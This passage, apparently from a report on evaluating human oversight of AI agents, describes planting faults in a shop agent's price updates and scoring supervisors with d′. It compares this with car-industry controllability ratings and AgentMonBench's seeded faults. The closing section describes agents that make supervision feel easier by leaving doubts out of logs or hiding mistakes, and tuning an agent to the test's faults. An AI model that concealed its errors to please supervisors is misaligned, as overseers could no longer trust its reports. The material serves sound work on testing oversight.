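The evaluator then plants a wrong price in 20 of the 200 batches. Ideally, the evaluator causes the error before the agent writes its log, for instance by giving the agent a faulty rule for packs. If the evaluator changed only the finished page, the log would still show the right price, and the supervisor could spot the error from the mismatch.

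Three of the ten updates contain no planted faults. If every update had one, supervisors would soon learn to keep looking until they found it. The updates without planted faults also show how often supervisors stop sound work. But the agent may make mistakes of its own, so someone has to check every page afterwards. Otherwise a supervisor who caught one of those mistakes would appear to have raised a false alarm.

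One faulty batch in ten is probably more than a good agent would produce, and may keep supervisors unusually alert. Rarer faults would be more realistic, but the study would need more people or more hours to collect as many decisions about faulty work.

Each supervisor spends two two-hour sessions with each agent, and the faults come at random times. Short trials would probably make the agents look easier to supervise than they are, since people in Anthropic's planted-command experiment refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Driving researchers also use long sessions. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator study in which the car drove itself for 50 minutes before people had to take over and avoid an accident ahead. The sessions add up to 576 hours of supervision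 for the shop, which is why a valid rating would be so useful.

Half of the supervisors learn to use the scale before they start, and the others get only the form. The trained group shows whether the scale can work at all, and the untrained group shows whether it would work in an ordinary office. The training should explain the scores without mentioning where these agents tend to fail, because knowing that would improve people's error-finding as well as their ratings.

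Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021) point out in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval* that a test of a driving system could give different results with weak drivers than with average or strong ones. The evaluator should therefore recruit people with different levels of knowledge about agents and about shop prices, and record those levels.

Supervisors rate each agent before they learn about its faults. A later rating would partly reflect how many faults they had missed, so it would correlate with how many they found even if they had noticed nothing wrong while supervising. The evaluator can collect a second rating after revealing the faults, since test pilots also know how well they landed when they give a score. The first rating still matters most for the validation, because nobody reveals the faults in everyday use.

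### Scoring what supervisors catch

The evaluator works out five scores for each supervisor and agent.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | The share of faulty batches that the supervisor sends back |
| False-alarm rate | The share of sound batches that the supervisor sends back |
| Sensitivity (d′) | The z-score of the detection rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate |
| Time to correct | The time from when the wrong price appears until the right one replaces it |
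| Damage left | The loss that remains after the supervisor has repaired everything they found |

A z-score converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28.

The idea behind d′ is that every batch arouses some suspicion, and faulty batches arouse more on average. The supervisor sends back any batch that arouses more than a certain amount. A cautious supervisor sets that threshold low, catching more faults but also rejecting more sound work. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and faulty batches, moving the threshold changes the rejection rates for both but not d′. It therefore measures how well a supervisor can tell bad work from good, regardless of how willing they are to object. A supervisor who guesses has a d′ of 0.

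Suppose one agent sends a short, reassuring summary with each batch, another shows each live price beside the price list, and a third marks most of its batches as uncertain. The table gives invented results for one supervisor, assuming that each fault the supervisor misses costs £30 and faults corrected in time cost nothing.

| Agent | First rating | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Median time to correct | Damage left |
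|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 2 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 1.90 | 11 minutes | £240 |
| Comparison | 5 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 2.56 | 6 minutes | £60 |
| Warning | 7 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 108 of 180 (60%) | 1.03 | 14 minutes | £60 |

For the summary agent, d′ is 0.253 − (−1.645), or 1.90. For the comparison agent, it is 1.282 − (−1.282), or 2.56. The supervisor found the summary agent much easier to supervise but was worse at telling its bad work from its good work. The third agent's poor rating was accurate, though, so ratings can be useful for rejecting bad agents even if they can't be used to pick the best one.

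The comparison and warning agents would rank equally on detection rate alone, but with the warning agent the supervisor sent back 60 per cent of the sound batches. The many warnings also made it harder to see which batches needed attention.

The median times include the faults that the supervisor never corrected, which count as longer than any recorded time. Without them, the summary agent's median might fall to 5 minutes, and it would look quicker to correct than the comparison agent. If a supervisor catches all 20 faults, the z-score of that 100 per cent rate is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a fault to the number caught and one to the total, which gives 20.5 out of 21, and to adjust the false alarms in the same way.

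To measure the damage left, the supervisor must try to undo the errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds weaker evidence for agents' recovery from errors than for their growing range of actions. It also warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. For example, even if the button worked, the shop would still have lost money if restoring the pack prices wiped out other corrections.

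### Agreement between raters

A rating is of little use if it depends mainly on the rater. Naujoks and colleagues developed a scale that trained raters use to score videos of drivers taking back control from an automated car. Like the Cooper-Harper scale, it uses a decision tree and runs from 1 to 10. A collision scores 10, endangering someone scores 7 to 9, and driving errors score 4 to 6. Training takes about three hours, plus about two more to discuss practice clips.

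Five raters tried an early version on 45 clips. Their agreement averaged 0.44 on weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Without one rater, who had missed some of the relevant errors, agreement on five broad categories was 0.51. After the researchers clarified the definitions, two of the five scored the same clips again and reached 0.88. That probably overstates the improvement, because they had seen the clips before. Three newly trained raters reached 0.67 on clips of 66 other drivers, but differed by more than three points on six of them.

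The new raters' scores correlated at 0.67 with the car's maximum sideways acceleration. The raters could see the car swerve, so some of that correlation was inevitable. A supervisor who rates an agent before learning about the errors they missed can't take those errors into account, so there is less reason to expect a strong correlation.

Even if ratings and error-finding are closely linked, unreliable measures can hide it. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences instead of chance, from 0 to 1. A supervisor's mood may change a rating, and a few lucky catches may change d′. If these chance errors are unrelated, they widen the spread of both scores without making them move together any more than before. The correlation shrinks accordingly:

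observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of d′)

Suppose the true correlation between ratings and oversight success is 0.6, with ratings reversed so that a higher number means an easier agent. If the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.30, or about 0.33. A study would need about 70 supervisors to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that small, compared with about 20 for a correlation of 0.6.

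Low reliability is a danger here. With only 20 faults, a detection rate of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate of 39 to 78 per cent. Averaging four comparable ratings would raise reliability from 0.6 to 0.86, and using four times as many batches would raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. With both changes, the observed correlation would be about 0.50.

The formula helps a researcher decide whether a link exists, but it doesn't make a single rating more reliable. For a buyer who has only one supervisor's opinion of an agent, the observed 0.33 is the better guide to that opinion's value.

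A buyer needs to know whether supervisors are better at catching errors by the agents they find easier, so the evaluator must compare ratings with d′ across agents. A correlation among supervisors of a single agent could arise simply because people who know the shop well find the agent easier and also catch more of its errors. With three agents, ratings and d′ would produce the same ranking by chance one time in six. A firmer answer would need perhaps ten agents or versions of an agent, with each supervisor rating several. The evaluator could also test each agent on its own, for example by measuring its consistency over repeated runs, and check whether the results predict d′ better than the ratings do.

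### How the car industry judges controllability

Carmakers already have to judge whether ordinary people can cope when a machine goes wrong. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in cars' electrical and electronic systems, includes a measure of this called controllability. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains it as the ability to avoid harm through the "timely reactions of the persons involved". The standard has four controllability classes, and the table shows the share of people who can usually avoid harm in each.

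| Class | Description | Share who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99 per cent or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90 per cent or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90 per cent |

Engineers combine the class with the severity of the possible injuries and how often the dangerous situation occurs to decide how strict the requirements for preventing a fault should be. The requirements are less strict when people can cope with the fault better. For example, when the possible injuries are the most severe and the situation is among the most common, a hazard in class C3 requires the strictest safety level, D, while one in C1 requires only level B.

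The result depends on how closely engineers assume people are watching. NHTSA's analysts assessed partly automated cars twice, once with an engaged driver and once with a driver who had stopped watching, because some drivers misuse these systems. An evaluator of agents could similarly test supervisors who have nothing else to do and supervisors who are also serving customers.

Some controllability ratings rely on expert judgement. *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders* (2015) presents a method for expert motorcycle riders to assign the classes consistently. Other ratings come from tests with ordinary drivers. The European project RESPONSE wrote a voluntary code of practice for driver-assistance systems, under which a carmaker can support a C2 rating by showing that 20 out of 20 ordinary drivers cope with the fault. EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of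 Automated Driving Functions* (2022) later extended this kind of guidance to automated driving.

The test gives a lower bound on the share of all drivers who would cope. If that share is p, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers all cope is p multiplied by itself 20 times. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

If fewer than 86 per cent of drivers could cope, a perfect result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so the carmaker can be 95 per cent confident that at least 86 per cent would cope. That is slightly below the 90 per cent in the definition of C2. Showing 90 per cent with the same confidence would require 29 drivers, all of them coping, and showing the 99 per cent for C1 would require 299.

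The same calculation applies to supervisors. Suppose 20 people each watch the price agent, and all catch a planted command that would delete the customer database. As many as 14 per cent of similar supervisors might still miss it. To show with the same confidence that no more than one in 10,000 would miss it, the evaluator would need about 30,000 people, all catching the command. For a disaster nobody can undo, removing the agent's permission to delete the database is better than running a larger test.

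Twenty catches by one supervisor are much weaker evidence than one catch each by 20 people, because the bound depends on sampling different people. The bound also applies only to the fault and conditions tested. If every supervisor catches the deletion command, that doesn't show whether they would catch a slow leak of customer data.

The test is also strict, since a system that 99 per cent of drivers could control would still fail 18 per cent of the time. If only 90 per cent could control it, it would pass just 12 per cent of the time. A good agent can therefore fail a small study, and a pass gives little evidence about rare failures.

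Driverless cars need a different approach, because nobody is there to take over. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose measuring whether the car can reach a safe state by itself and whether people nearby can predict its movements. They argue that an engineer who reports a success rate should also report the lower confidence bound, the sample size, the conditions and what counted as a failure. A claim that "95 per cent of supervisors caught the fault" needs the same details.

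No calculation can determine how high the bound should be. Westerhuis and colleagues call this an ethical matter, since any threshold below 100 per cent means accepting some risk. They compare it with legal alcohol limits for drivers, which are based partly on a study of about 6,000 people involved in collisions and more than 7,000 others. Nobody has comparable data linking a supervisor's d′ to the harm agents cause.

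### Test material from AgentMonBench

Planting realistic faults takes a lot of work. AgentMonBench, which Sun, Yan and colleagues published in October in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), may provide ready-made material for coding agents. It tests whether AI models can find consequential choices that a user has not seen and might want to check. It has three sets of 100 examples each.

| Set | Contents | What it could test in a supervisor |
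|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 484 requirements deleted from task documents, although the code still implements them | Noticing a choice that the instructions left open |
| SilentSwap | 500 changes to how programs behave, five in each | Catching seeded faults |
| FeedbackTrace | 100 choices by agents in real coding sessions, each followed by an objection from the user | Spotting a questionable choice in a real log |

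SilentSwap is the closest to the planted pack prices. In one kind of change, a program that should accept only exact answers starts accepting similar ones. After each change, Sun and colleagues checked that the program's existing tests still passed and that a special test of the original behaviour failed. The fault is therefore real, but a supervisor who relied on the existing tests would miss it.

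The researchers also measured false alarms, using 50 cases from each set with something to report and 50 without. In the real coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90 per cent of the cases that needed attention and 88 per cent of those that didn't. Its d′ was only 0.11, so its high detection rate came almost entirely from flagging nearly everything. GLM-5.3 had a d′ of 0.26 with the raw logs. When the researchers grouped the evidence by activity, its d′ rose to 1.09, and it flagged 54 per cent of the cases that needed attention and 16 per cent of the others. Nobody has shown that grouping the evidence would help people as much, but the same cases could be used to test this.

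The models often missed a choice even when the evidence was in front of them, as in every miss the researchers examined in the real sessions. A study of people should therefore record which pages supervisors open. A better alert might help a supervisor who never looked at the relevant page, but one who looked and saw nothing wrong probably needs a clearer explanation or more knowledge.

This material covers only software, so the supervisors would have to be programmers. The SilentSwap faults come without an agent's log, and five in one program is far more than a supervisor would normally meet. FeedbackTrace includes only choices that users objected to, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Developers can also study the published examples, so an evaluator would do better to make new faults by the same method.

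### Tuning agents to please raters

If buyers compared agents by their ratings, developers would try to raise those ratings. Some changes would help supervisors, such as removing needless steps or making the stop command faster. Others would only make supervision feel easier, such as having the agent leave its doubts about pack prices out of the log. Experiments have shown that presenting the same explanation differently can make a program feel more predictable without a matching improvement in people's forecasts.

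This can happen without developers intending it. If they test several versions of an interface and keep whichever gets the best rating, they may gradually remove the details that help supervisors find errors. The risk is greater if they train the agent directly on ratings, as in the training loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

One safeguard is to count a rating only if the agent meets minimum standards for fault detection, false alarms and remaining damage. In the invented example, the summary agent would fail because supervisors caught only 60 per cent of its faults. The rating would then help buyers choose among the agents that passed.

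Schömig, Kremer and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*, a usability test for partly automated cars. They focus on effectiveness, which they measure by how many people meet a set criterion, and state that their procedure does not assess safety. An agent's developer should not present a good satisfaction score as a safety result either.

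An independent evaluator should choose the supervisors and faults, and should repeat the study for each new version of the agent. If the ratings improve while d′ stays the same or falls, buyers should stop relying on the ratings until someone finds out why. Supervisors could also rate the agent again after the evaluator reveals the faults. A large drop in their ratings would suggest that the agent had hidden its mistakes well.

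Developers can also tune an agent to the faults used in the test. An agent that always flags packs of six would do well in the shop's test, even if it still mispriced gift sets without warning. The evaluator therefore needs new kinds of fault in each round. Publishing the old faults after each round would let developers learn from the results and fix those faults, without revealing the ones in the next round.
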